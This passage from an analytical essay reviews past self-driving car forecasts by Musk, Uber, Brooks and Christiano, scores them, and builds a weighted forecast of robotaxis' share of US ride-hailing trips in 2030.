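An expert's field seems to affect their forecast less than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on most questions. Grace and colleagues compared the 2057 date for human-level AI from their survey of machine learning researchers with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, where the median was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts. Knowing a field well is also different from being good at forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues concede about their own respondents.

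Another way is to choose people by their forecasting record. In 2016 the Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, ran a public contest on Good Judgment Open with 13 questions about new vehicle technology, four of them about self-driving. The institute's *What We Learned, and What’s Next, In Our Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge* reports 1,530 forecasters and over 9,500 forecasts by the time the contest closed on 1 January 2017. Organisers can use questions that settle within months to find out who is accurate, then ask those people about 2030. It is uncertain whether skill at predicting the next few months carries over to the next five years.

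The wording of a question can change the answer more than the choice of experts. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents when human-level AI would have a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and got 17 years. They asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible within fixed numbers of years, and those answers implied a 50 per cent chance at 34 years. When they asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Nobody knows which way of asking about dates is more accurate, so the researchers use both and give them equal weight.

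The researchers also average probabilities instead of dates, and a survey on robotaxis could easily do the same. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each respondent's pairs and average the curves. If one expert is sure of 2028 and another is sure of 2040, the average date is 2034, which neither believes. Averaging their curves puts half the probability on each expert's date.

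A survey that asks for both a date and a cost should tie them to the same milestone. It should also ask how much money is still to be spent, and separate spending on research from spending on cars and depots. Otherwise, when the cost estimate rises between surveys, nobody can tell whether the software got harder to finish or the respondents started counting more of the fleet.

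## How past self-driving forecasts turned out

Many of the dates people predicted for self-driving cars have now passed, so a forecaster can check how far off they were before relying on new ones. Executives mostly predicted dates that were far too early. Sceptics did better, though one prominent sceptic was about eight years too late on an important prediction.

### Eighteen missed deadlines

On 27 March 2017, Brooks saved a list of predictions about driverless cars, mostly from executives of large companies. In his third annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) reported that 12 of the 21 predicted dates had passed unmet. The January 2026 version of the list has 20 predictions. Eighteen were due by then, and Brooks counts none of them as met, even late.

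A record of 0 out of 18 doesn't prove that such predictions always fail. If each had an independent 15 per cent chance of coming true, all 18 would fail about one time in twenty. The predictions also weren't independent, because the companies faced the same technical problems and read each other's announcements. One shared mistake about the difficulty of city driving could account for most of the misses.

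Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has predicted some form of full autonomy every year since 2013. The table lists one forecast from each year. Where Musk named only a year, the lead time is counted to December of that year.

| Made | What Musk expected | Deadline | Lead time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Cars drive 90 per cent of miles themselves | Sep 2016 | 36 |
| Oct 2014 | Passengers can sleep until they arrive | 2023 | 110 |
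| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | Dec 2017 | 24 |
| Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | Dec 2017 | 14 |
| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel | May 2019 | 24 |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | 2019 | 13 |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | 20 |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 | 2020 | 5 |
| Jan 2021 | Cars more reliable than a human driver | 2021 | 11 |
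| Apr 2022 | Software that matches human driving | 2022 | 8 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | 2023 | 7 |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | 14 |
| Jul 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | 2025 | 5 |
| Dec 2026 | Unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth | 2027 | 12 |

Tesla met none of the thirteen deadlines that have passed. It came closest in Texas, where it began taking safety operators out of its robotaxis in January 2026, a few weeks after the deadline Musk had set in 2024. Across the thirteen forecasts, the median time from forecast to deadline was 14 months. The most cautious forecast was one of the earliest, and a year after making it Musk moved the date six years earlier.

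The latest forecast is in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). Musk's date for full autonomy has slipped by ten years in the eleven years since his December 2015 forecast. After thirteen failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in 2027 at 1 in 15, or about 7 per cent. That is probably too high, since self-driving "everywhere on Earth" is harder than most of what Musk predicted before.

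Musk's forecasts have been more accurate for events that Tesla could bring about by itself within a year. Tesla released highway driver assistance in October 2015, as Musk had forecast a year earlier. In June 2025, a Tesla drove itself from the factory to its buyer's home by the date he had given. Cybercab production began in April 2026 as planned, though very slowly.

Musk was less late in meeting his targets for fleet size than his targets for software. Tesla had aimed for 1,500 robotaxis by the end of 2025, with 500 around Austin and 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. It ended the year with about 30 around Austin and 130 in the Bay Area, where the cars had people at the wheel, according to IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30*. In June 2026 the whole driverless fleet was still 59 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world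 traffic* (2026). But by mid-November Texas had 1,507 Teslas registered for driverless operation. If most of them carry passengers, Tesla reached its total less than a year late, although not in the places it had named.

### Uber's plan for 75,000 cars

Uber's internal forecasts became public through Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit. In about May 2016, Uber expected to have 13,000 self-driving cars by 2019, and four months later it raised the number to more than 75,000, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn’t believe in Uber’s self-driving taxis* (2019). Uber planned to do without safety drivers by 2020. In an early presentation, it projected that the cars would make a profit by 2018, while it was spending $20 million a month on development, as FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* reported. FreightWaves gives 2022 as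 the date for the 75,000 cars, but CarsGuide gives 2019 for the cars and 2022 for a service in 13 cities, which fits the Fast Company account better.

A forecaster who knew Uber's budget could have seen a problem with its target of 75,000 cars. Equipping a test car cost at least $250,000, so equipping 75,000 would have cost almost $19 billion, or 78 years of spending at Uber's rate. Even at a tenth of that price, the equipment alone would have used nearly eight years' budget. Waymo's fleet of nearly 4,000 in October 2026 is still less than a third of Uber's smaller target for 2019.

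Nobody at Uber had vetted the numbers, and the head of its self-driving unit, Eric Meyhofer, called them "hypothetical scenarios". The jump from 13,000 to 75,000 in four months suggests that his description was fair, although Uber had a reason to play the numbers down in court. Waymo was claiming $1.85 billion in damages, while Uber's expert thought $605,000 was appropriate, and a larger expected business would probably have supported a larger claim.

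By late 2020, Uber's car still couldn't drive more than half a mile without a problem, according to Peers in *Uber's Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business*. When Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, it also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26 per cent stake, Fortune (2020) reported.

By 2019 Uber's public forecasts had become much more cautious. Its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that year that it would take more than 50 years for all of Uber's cars to be driverless (Planetizen, 2019). Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project before running Aurora, expected driverless cars to spread slowly over 30 to 50 years (The Ringer, May 2019). Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. That did not necessarily make either man wrong, because both were talking about replacing almost every human driver. Uber's old plan concerned its first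 large fleet, so comparing only the dates would wrongly suggest that the industry had pushed the same event back by half a century.

### Companies that kept to their dates

In 2017 Honda expected to have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020. It launched one in March 2021, about three months late, as Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* noted. Honda's target was much easier than its rivals' because a Level 3 car can hand the driving back to a person.

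Waymo has a better record with a harder product. It promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. For 2026 it promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and by 24 February it was carrying passengers in all five, although some cities were open only to invited riders at first. That makes seven promised cities out of seven, compared with Brooks's 0 out of 18. The executives of 2017 were predicting when their engineers would solve an unsolved problem, whereas Waymo was predicting where it would take software that already worked, and it controlled most of the remaining steps.

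### What the early dates were for

An executive's forecast usually serves some purpose besides informing people, such as supporting the company's share price. Tesla's car business has been shrinking for several years, and the Los Angeles Times attributes the rise in the company's market value almost entirely to Musk's promises about driverless cars and robots. Tesla is now worth $1.68 trillion, according to Ehsan. Brooks thought Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis had helped the share price, and that the forecasts Musk replaced it with in 2020 had helped it again.

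Uber and Lyft were losing money on rides, and driverless cars let them tell investors that they would eventually make a profit. The Ringer describes the technology as a hedge for Detroit's car makers, who feared that Silicon Valley would displace them. Predicting an early arrival probably also helped companies hire, because engineers would rather join a project that seems about to succeed.

The forecasts also helped Tesla sell cars. Buyers paid in advance for software that was supposed to let their car earn money as a taxi when they weren't using it. Brooks calls this prospect the "carrot" that persuaded many of them to pay. He admits that he believed part of it, since his 2018 predictions assumed that robotaxis would double as ordinary cars.

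Investors who sued Tesla over Musk's statements lost in September 2024, though the judge left them free to file again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "puffery", meaning optimism too vague for investors to rely on. A forecaster can reasonably treat the statements as too vague to rely on as well.

A date in an announcement is therefore closer to a target than to a median forecast. This doesn't show that the executives were lying. Uber's private presentations were as optimistic as its public ones, although managers also have a reason to sound optimistic inside a company, where they compete for budgets. Forecasters can also learn from what executives say when a promise would bind them. Ehsan reports that Musk became cautious when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, minutes after his forecast for the whole Earth.

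### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 because he thought expectations had become unrealistic. Most are predictions that something would not happen before a given year. In the last column of the table, Waymo's cars count as driverless, although Brooks usually doesn't count them that way.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 or 2022 | October 2020 (Phoenix area) or June 2024 (San Francisco) |
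| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | February or August 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Not yet |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | June 2024 (San Francisco), with some limits on stops |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, but by 2031 | Not yet |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village and in Cambridgeport, near Boston | 2035 | Not yet |

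The first row has two dates because Brooks's 2021 scorecard gives 2022 and his 2026 scorecard gives 2021, which is probably a copying error. The ten-city prediction looks accurate. It also required that people could drive the cars themselves at other times, which Waymo doesn't offer, so the full prediction is even less likely to be wrong than the table suggests.

Brooks's least accurate prediction was about pick-up and drop-off anywhere. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He created a new category for the prediction, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong. The category covers events that seem to have happened although the companies haven't delivered what they promised.

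His main defence is that remote staff still help the cars. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and, on about two dozen rides in 2025, rarely dropped him right at his house. This second complaint is a fair objection to the word "anywhere", however one settles the dispute over remote assistance.

Some readers think Brooks reads his terms too strictly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter complained that his bar was vague enough to exclude anything Waymo might do. Even one request for help every thousand miles would add up to billions of requests if all American driving were automated, so Brooks could still say the cars weren't driving themselves. Others wanted him to move his predictions to a site where somebody else would judge them.

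A year later, in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread calvinfo started on the same forum, a reader accused Brooks of "heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed to Waymo's roughly 10,000 miles per disengagement in California. Another replied that disengagement reports leave out remote assistance, so they can't settle the matter. A third defended Brooks by saying he had always meant Level 5, but withdrew the defence when shown that Brooks had written Level 4. The original wording was too loose, since even a supporter who had read every scorecard got the level wrong.

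Brooks at least holds the executives to the same standard as himself. Anyone who counts Waymo's service has to mark him wrong about 2032, but in fairness should also credit anyone, including the people he was criticising, who predicted driverless taxis in a limited area by 2021.

Brooks's newest statement weakens the defence a little. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks 2026), he relaxed his terms for the fifty-city prediction so that services with remote staff count. He then declared it correct eighteen months early because he couldn't see Waymo going from ten cities to fifty in 2027. He is very likely right. But the relaxed terms did not hurt that prediction, while applying them to his 2032 prediction would have made it a clear miss.

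The form of the predictions also makes them hard to get wrong. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so anyone who picks late enough dates will have a nearly perfect record for decades. A commenter in the 2025 discussion made this complaint, and another answered that the predictions were bold as a reply to the overconfident forecasts executives were making in 2017. The dates were a good correction to those forecasts, but a city planner can't use them to decide whether to expect robotaxis in 2029 or 2049.

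### Sixty per cent by July 2023

Forecasts given as odds are easier to score than forecasts given as dates. In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride-hailing in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets because almost everyone he talked to disagreed with him. In April 2016, after 10 to 20 hours of reading about the field, he put the chance at 60 per cent. His estimate had fallen below 50 per cent by 2018, and he lost the bet in July 2023.

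Christiano had reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people are too quick to assume that today's limitations will last. Most of the experts he consulted thought 50 per cent was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. This is some evidence against the usual story that everyone in the field was wildly optimistic, though people who agreed with Christiano had no reason to bet against him. Some specialists in other areas expected more. A computer scientist recalled on the blog Computational Complexity (2021) having thought that self-driving cars would be commonplace by 2020.

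Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30 to 40 per cent, and that 10 per cent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). It shows how both opinions can be right even though he lost.

| Forecast | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it happens | Average score if the true chance was 35% |
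|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

Lower scores are better, so on the actual outcome the forecaster who said 10 per cent wins easily. But somebody who had said 0 per cent would have done better still, and that would have been a foolish forecast in 2016. The last column is a fairer test. If the true chance was *q*, a forecast of *p* scores on average

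*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the same for everybody, so forecasters differ only in the squared distance between *p* and *q*. If *q* is 35 per cent, the middle of Christiano's later range, forecasts of 60 and 10 per cent are equally bad because each is 25 points away.

Nobody can observe *q*, and one outcome is weak evidence about it. The event had a 40 per cent chance of not happening if *q* was 60 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance if *q* was 30 per cent. Someone who thought beforehand that *q* was equally likely to be 60, 30 or 10 per cent should, after July 2023, give those values probabilities of 20, 35 and 45 per cent. That is a move towards the sceptics, but the 60 per cent estimate is still quite possible.

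The dozen bets don't help us tell the forecasters apart, because they all depended on nearly the same event. We would need many independent questions. If events of this kind happen 30 per cent of the time, somebody who always says 60 per cent will have an average Brier score of 0.30, and somebody who always says 30 per cent will average 0.21 (lower is better). Luck can easily hide a gap that small. It takes nearly 40 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error, and self-driving hasn't had 40 independent milestones.

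When he conceded the bets, Christiano gave a new median of 2.5 years until members of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. That put the median in January 2026. Waymo's service reached its tenth metropolitan area about a month later, on 24 February, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. If services open only to invited riders don't count, the tenth came on 20 August, about seven months after the median.

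The February date is defensible because Waymo invited many people. It had carried nearly 150,000 people from its interest list in Dallas by the time it opened the service there to everyone in August. The forecast was impressively close on either date, but partly by luck. Christiano had changed the figure from 2 years to 2.5 within a minute of posting it, and he cited the change as a sign of how unstable the figure was.

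He also gave a median of 3.5 years, or January 2027, for a stricter version in which the service must cover more than half of each city's commutes. Austin may be the only city that meets this condition today, so the milestone will almost certainly come later than he forecast.

### What the forecasting sites got right

Public forecasting sites have resolved only a few questions about robotaxis, most of them covering a year or two. One can be compared directly with Tesla's target of operating in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. Good Judgment Open's users gave a 57 per cent chance to the correct answer, "2 or 3", for a Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better). A forecaster certain that Tesla would meet its target would have scored 1. This comparison overstates the crowd's skill if its forecast came late in the year, when the answer was easier to see.

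Metaculus users were also right to doubt the self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco. But ambitious events with close deadlines usually don't happen in time, so this is weak evidence of skill.

The crowd on Good Judgment Open now seems to have made the opposite mistake in its forecast for the end of 2027, because Tesla already covers more areas than the "five or fewer" that the crowd favoured. If Tesla doesn't withdraw from any of them, the crowd's 55 per cent forecast will score 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50 per cent forecast would score. Forecasters who doubted Tesla had been right for a decade, but on this kind of question they stopped being right once Tesla had removed the staff from its cars.

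### How large a correction to make

A forecast's total delay is the sum of its slips until the event happens. To compare short forecasts with long ones, we can divide the actual wait by the expected wait. A ratio of 2 means the event took twice as long as the forecaster expected.

| Forecast | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | 2 | Over 11 so far | Over 5 |
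| Musk, 2019: Tesla robotaxis without staff, in any number | Up to 1.7 | 6.8 | 4 |
| Honda, 2017: Level 3 car | 3 to 4 | About 3 months more | 1.1 |
| Christiano, 2016: ten cities | 7.3 | 9.9 or 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Christiano, 2023: ten cities | 2.5 | 2.6 or 3.1 | 1.0 or 1.2 |
| Brooks, 2018: stops anywhere in part of a city | At least 14 | 6.4 | Under 0.5 |

The ratio of 1.4 for Christiano's first forecast is slightly too low. He gave a 60 per cent chance by July 2023, so his 50 per cent date must have been earlier.

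These few cases suggest a rough correction of multiplying the wait by at least 4 when an executive promises a new ability, and by 1 to 1.4 when an independent forecaster gives odds. When a company with working software announces its next cities, adding a few months at most is probably enough. Sceptics' dates may be too late, but one bad miss by Brooks isn't enough to say by how much. McKinsey's respondents belong somewhere between the executives and the independent forecasters, since their dates slipped by two to three years between 2021 and 2023 and then by a year at most.

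If a forecaster expects a milestone at the end of 2030, about four years from now, multiplying the wait by 1.4 moves the date to the middle of 2032, while multiplying it by 4 moves it to the end of 2042. The choice of category therefore matters more than the forecast itself, and it is often unclear which category applies. Musk's forecasts would fall into the first category for a car that drives anywhere and perhaps the third for the next city in Texas.

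The ratios also leave out the worst failures. Uber's 75,000 cars never arrived, so that forecast has no actual wait from which to calculate a ratio. Leaving out such cases makes the correction too small, and so does counting only the delay so far.

Adding a fixed number of years to a forecast is useless if the predicted date keeps slipping, because the corrected date slips just as fast. Somebody who had added five years to each of Musk's forecasts would have expected full autonomy at the end of 2022, then 2024, then 2028, and would now expect it at the end of 2032. A forecaster who notices this pattern should disregard the predicted date and estimate the arrival of full autonomy some other way.

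An expert who has watched ten years of missed deadlines has probably already added some delay to their forecast. If so, multiplying their predicted wait by 1.4 would correct for the same delays twice, so it helps to check whether they have made such an adjustment before making another.

Excusing past delays as bad luck, though, would make the correction too small. Christiano thought the pandemic had been a major setback for ride-hailing, which seems right. Brooks refuses to make any allowance for it, because leaving out unexpected events is what makes forecasts too optimistic. The next ten years will also bring surprises, and most surprises delay projects.

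### The forecasts that people forget

In 2017, Mitch Bainwol, who headed the trade group for most large car makers in the US, gave the Senate a much more cautious forecast than those on Brooks's list. He expected Level 4 cars in limited areas around 2021 and no sales of fully automated cars to the public before 2025, according to the blog Observational Epidemiology (2017). Waymo opened its service in October 2020, and Tesla plans to deliver the first Cybercabs to private buyers this month. McKinsey also predicted in 2017 that Level 4 cars would probably appear in restricted areas within five years, and that validating them might take years.

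People rarely repeat these forecasts. Articles about failed predictions are much more likely to quote Lyft's president, John Zimmer, who claimed in 2016 that most Lyft rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years, or Business Insider, which predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. Gizmodo Australia includes both in its list, though it also praises Honda and McKinsey.

This could greatly distort a correction. Suppose that in 2017, 20 forecasters said 2020 and 80 said 2027, and that journalists later repeated each 2020 forecast ten times as often as each 2027 forecast. The average original forecast was between 2025 and 2026, but the average across the journalists' repetitions is 2022. Anyone who measured the industry's optimism from old headlines would overestimate it by more than three years, and would then push a sober forecaster's date back much too far.

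The remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone knows how they turned out, and to keep all of them. Surveys and forecasting sites do this automatically. For executives' forecasts, someone would have to record every dated statement from a fixed set of companies, including routine ones such as Waymo's list of cities planned for the next year.

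## Combining the evidence: a worked forecast for 2030

Robotaxis provide a little under 1 per cent of US ride-hailing trips today. Waymo's growth, the industry's plans and the published forecasts together suggest a share of about 10 per cent in 2030, with an 80 per cent chance that it will be between 3 and 25 per cent.

### The question and its denominator

The Forecasting Research Institute put this question to its expert panel. The question covers the whole year, and when the share is growing fast, the average for a year is well below the figure for its last quarter. The superforecaster Mayland reached 17.3 per cent by doubling the share six times, once a year, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2030. On the same trend, the average for 2030 would be about 13 per cent.

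The denominator is the number of ride-hailing trips Americans take in a year. The institute estimated that driverless cars provided 0.27 per cent of these trips in the last quarter of 2024, when Waymo was giving about 160,000 rides a week. That implies about 59 million trips a week, or 3.1 billion a year.

Sales figures lead to a similar estimate. In the Goldman Sachs report *Analyzing the impact of AI on profit pools*, Chang, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) estimate that Americans spent about $64 billion on ride-hailing with human drivers in 2025. Their forecast for Waymo implies a fare of about $19. At that price, $64 billion would pay for 3.4 billion rides. One panellist's figures implied 14 million trips a day, or 5.1 billion a year, which looks too high for today, though it may allow for growth.

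If the number of trips grows by just under 5 per cent a year, Americans will take about 4 billion in 2030, or 77 million a week.

### Whether Waymo's growth has lasted

Chang and colleagues collected the weekly figures that Waymo has announced.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| October 2024 | 150,000 |
| December 2024 | 175,000 |
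| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |

Rides grew tenfold in the 22 months from May 2024 to March 2026, doubling every 6.6 months on average. But growth slowed from a doubling every 4.7 months in the first half of the period to one every 11 months in the second.

California's filings show that growth has slowed further. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That record was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier, but at that rate rides take 20.5 months to double. September was also only 8 per cent above the previous weekly peak, in April, partly because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July. Rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August,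 then recovered in September as freeway access returned. California's freeways have been closed to Waymo again since November, so the next filing may show another dip.

National figures are less certain. Waymo's figure of "over 500,000" rides a week dates from March. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) estimates many more, the equivalent of about 920,000 a week. Herger took 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has just under a third of Waymo's cars, and scaled up to the whole fleet. But the filings show an average of 1.36 million rides a month for all of California in the third quarter, so his starting figure almost certainly includes Los Angeles. The two areas together have about 55 per cent of the fleet, and scaling up from that share lowers his estimate to about 580,000 rides a week.

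Scaling up September's California rides in the same way gives a national total of about 650,000 a week. If California still accounts for two-thirds of Waymo's rides, as it did in the spring, the total is about 540,000. An estimate of 600,000 seems reasonable, which makes Waymo's share of US trips about 0.9 per cent. The share has therefore doubled roughly every year since late 2024, as Mayland assumed it would.

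The forecast for 2030 depends heavily on which period's growth continues.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Waymo's weekly rides in mid-2030 | Share of US trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 months | US, May 2024 to March 2026 | 71 million | 93% |
| 11 months | US, April 2025 to March 2026 | 10.5 million | 14% |
| 20.5 months | California, September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.8 million | 4% |

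We can rule out the first row, because Waymo would need more than 400,000 cars, a hundred times its present fleet. The second row doesn't account for the slowdown since March. The third is probably too low for the whole country, because California is Waymo's most mature market and much of the future growth will come from new cities. A doubling time between the last two would give Waymo about 7 per cent.

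### Adding the other companies

Waymo's rivals are small but could grow quickly. Tesla had 1,302 cars on Texas's register of driverless vehicles on 11 November, up from 739 a month earlier, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). Waymo had 1,297. Registered cars may not be in service for either company.

Uber has ordered far more cars than it expects to run soon. S&P Global (2026) lists deals for at least 20,000 driverless Lucid cars and 10,000 from Rivian, with an option to raise the Rivian order to 40,000 if the technology meets certain targets. InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026) reports that Uber plans to have 2,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027, about half of them in the US. InsideEVs describes this as a $10 billion plan, which would be $5 million a car, so the money must also cover later purchases or other costs.

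Chang and colleagues expect 62,750 robotaxis in the US in 2030, of which Waymo would run about 26,000 and its rivals the rest, well over half. That seems optimistic about the rivals, because Waymo now provides nearly all the rides, so this forecast assumes that they will provide half as many rides as Waymo. The trend then gives about 11 per cent for all robotaxis.

### From rides to cars and dollars

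The number of cars needed for a given share of trips is the number of daily rides divided by the rides each car gives per day. Chang and colleagues estimate that a Waymo car gave 9 rides a day in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 24 in 2025, and they expect about 40 by 2030. Waymo now gives 600,000 rides a week with about 4,000 cars, or about 21 rides per car per day, so the improvement seems to have stalled. In the table, each car costs $100,000, roughly the low end of what Chang and colleagues say robotaxis have cost until now.

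| Share in 2030 | Rides a day | Cars at 24 rides a day | Cost | Cars at 40 rides a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55 million | 22,800 | $2.3 billion | 13,700 | $1.4 billion |
| 8% | 0.88 million | 36,500 | $3.7 billion | 21,900 | $2.2 billion |
| 10% | 1.10 million | 45,700 | $4.6 billion | 27,400 | $2.7 billion |
| 20% | 2.19 million | 91,300 | $9.1 billion | 54,800 | $5.5 billion |

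Waymo raised $21 billion in 2026, more than twice the cost of the cars needed for a 20 per cent share. Its newest model, the Ojai, is also cheaper to deploy, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Operating losses are a bigger expense than cars. Other Bets, the part of Alphabet that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). At that rate, four years of losses would total about $33 billion, although not all of it is Waymo's. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the same quarter, so it can afford these losses, but it has to remain willing to fund them.

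### What limits growth when money doesn't

Waymo spends most of its new money on expansion rather than research. Doubling that money buys about twice as many cars until the company runs short of something other than money. Until then, the elasticity is close to zero, compared with the 0.5 to 2 assumed for development.

Waymo's expansion plan suggests that the rate at which it can add cars would limit its growth before money does. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from 4,000 in October 2026. At $100,000 each, the extra 16,000 would cost $1.6 billion, about a third of its October loan. But Waymo would have to add more than 1,100 cars a month, and it has averaged fewer than 140 a month since November 2025, when it had about 2,500 (S&P Global, 2025).

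Waymo also aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of this year, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). With less than four weeks left, that looks out of reach unless it has thousands of finished cars waiting to enter service. It may have some, since it has 1,297 cars registered in Texas and Herger's figures show roughly 500 in service there in early September.

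Rides may also grow more slowly than the fleet. In California, Waymo drove 18 per cent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1 to 47.9 per cent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been driving in new areas to prepare for service there, or that the freeway pause may have left cars badly spread out. If the main reason is that the fleet outgrew demand, doubling the fleet in the same cities would produce far fewer than twice as many rides.

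Empty miles also cost money, because cars need help from remote staff whether or not anyone is riding. The filings list 161,824 remote assistance stops in the quarter, or one every 206 miles. That is much less often than the "every few miles" that Brooks said people generally believe, though the count may leave out requests that staff answered while the car kept moving. Charging is another constraint, because Waymo's cars already compete with private drivers for public chargers in San Diego County.

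Suppose Waymo reaches 20,000 cars at the end of 2028, a year late. If its fleet then grows by 40 per cent a year, the rate Chang and colleagues expect for its US fleet between 2027 and 2030, it will have about 33,000 cars by the middle of 2030. At 24 rides a day each, those cars would provide 7 per cent of US trips. Adding half as much for rivals brings the total to 11 per cent. This estimate is slightly high because some of the cars will go to London and Tokyo.

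### A check from San Francisco

A national share is also an average of local shares. Chang and colleagues cite data showing that Waymo had about 30 per cent of the San Francisco market 20 months after its full launch there. They note that the 20 largest US markets produce about 30 per cent of Uber's American ride-hailing sales. If robotaxis reached a 30 per cent share in all 20 markets by 2030 and operated nowhere else, their national share would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent.

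This estimate doesn't depend on how fast Waymo has grown nationally. It could be too low because robotaxis already run in smaller markets, and their share in San Francisco may still be rising. It could also be too high because some large cities have harsh winters or hostile regulators, and San Franciscans may be unusually keen on the technology.

### Goldman Sachs and the expert panel

In 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast that 35,000 robotaxis would have 8 per cent of the US ride-hailing market in 2030, with revenue of $7 billion. The bank has since replaced that forecast, though people still quote the 8 per cent. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) raised the revenue forecast to $19 billion. The expected fleet grew by a factor of 1.8 and revenue per car by 1.5, so on a log scale more than a third of the increase comes from assuming that each car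 will earn more.

In the worst case for human drivers in Goldman Sachs's new forecast, every robotaxi ride replaces a human-driven one, and robotaxis take $19 billion, or about 16 per cent, of ride-hailing sales in the US and Canada. In the same forecast, Chang and colleagues expected Waymo to average 960,000 US rides a week in 2026, but the actual average will probably be a little over half that.

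Murphy and colleagues collected the panel's medians, 20 per cent for experts and 8 for superforecasters, before the slowdown.

Progress in self-driving has taken up to 1.4 times as long as independent forecasters expected. The panel answered about five years before mid-2030. If progress again takes 1.4 times as long as expected, the share in mid-2030 will be what the panel expected 3.6 years after answering, in early 2029. The panel's median forecasts rose from 7 per cent for 2027 to 20 per cent for 2030, which implies about 12 per cent in early 2029. The same correction lowers Goldman Sachs's forecast from 16 per cent to about 10.

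In McKinsey's latest survey, experts expected most uses of self-driving to arrive one to two years later than they had in the previous survey. Delaying the panel's forecast by the same amount gives 10 to 14 per cent, so the correction to 12 per cent seems about right.

The superforecasters' 8 per cent probably allows for delays already, so it needs no correction. Their 2 per cent for 2027 is still achievable, since it would require an average of about 1.35 million robotaxi rides a week next year, a little over twice the present number. The experts' 7 per cent for that year would require about eight times the present number, which is less than the fourteenfold increase implied by 14 million trips a day but still very unlikely.

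### Weighting the methods

| Method | Share in 2030 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's growth, plus rivals | 11% | 25% |
| Fleet plans, a year late | 11% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 20% |
| San Francisco's share in 20 markets | 9% | 15% |
| Experts, corrected for slip | 12% | 10% |
| Goldman Sachs, corrected for slip | 10% | 10% |

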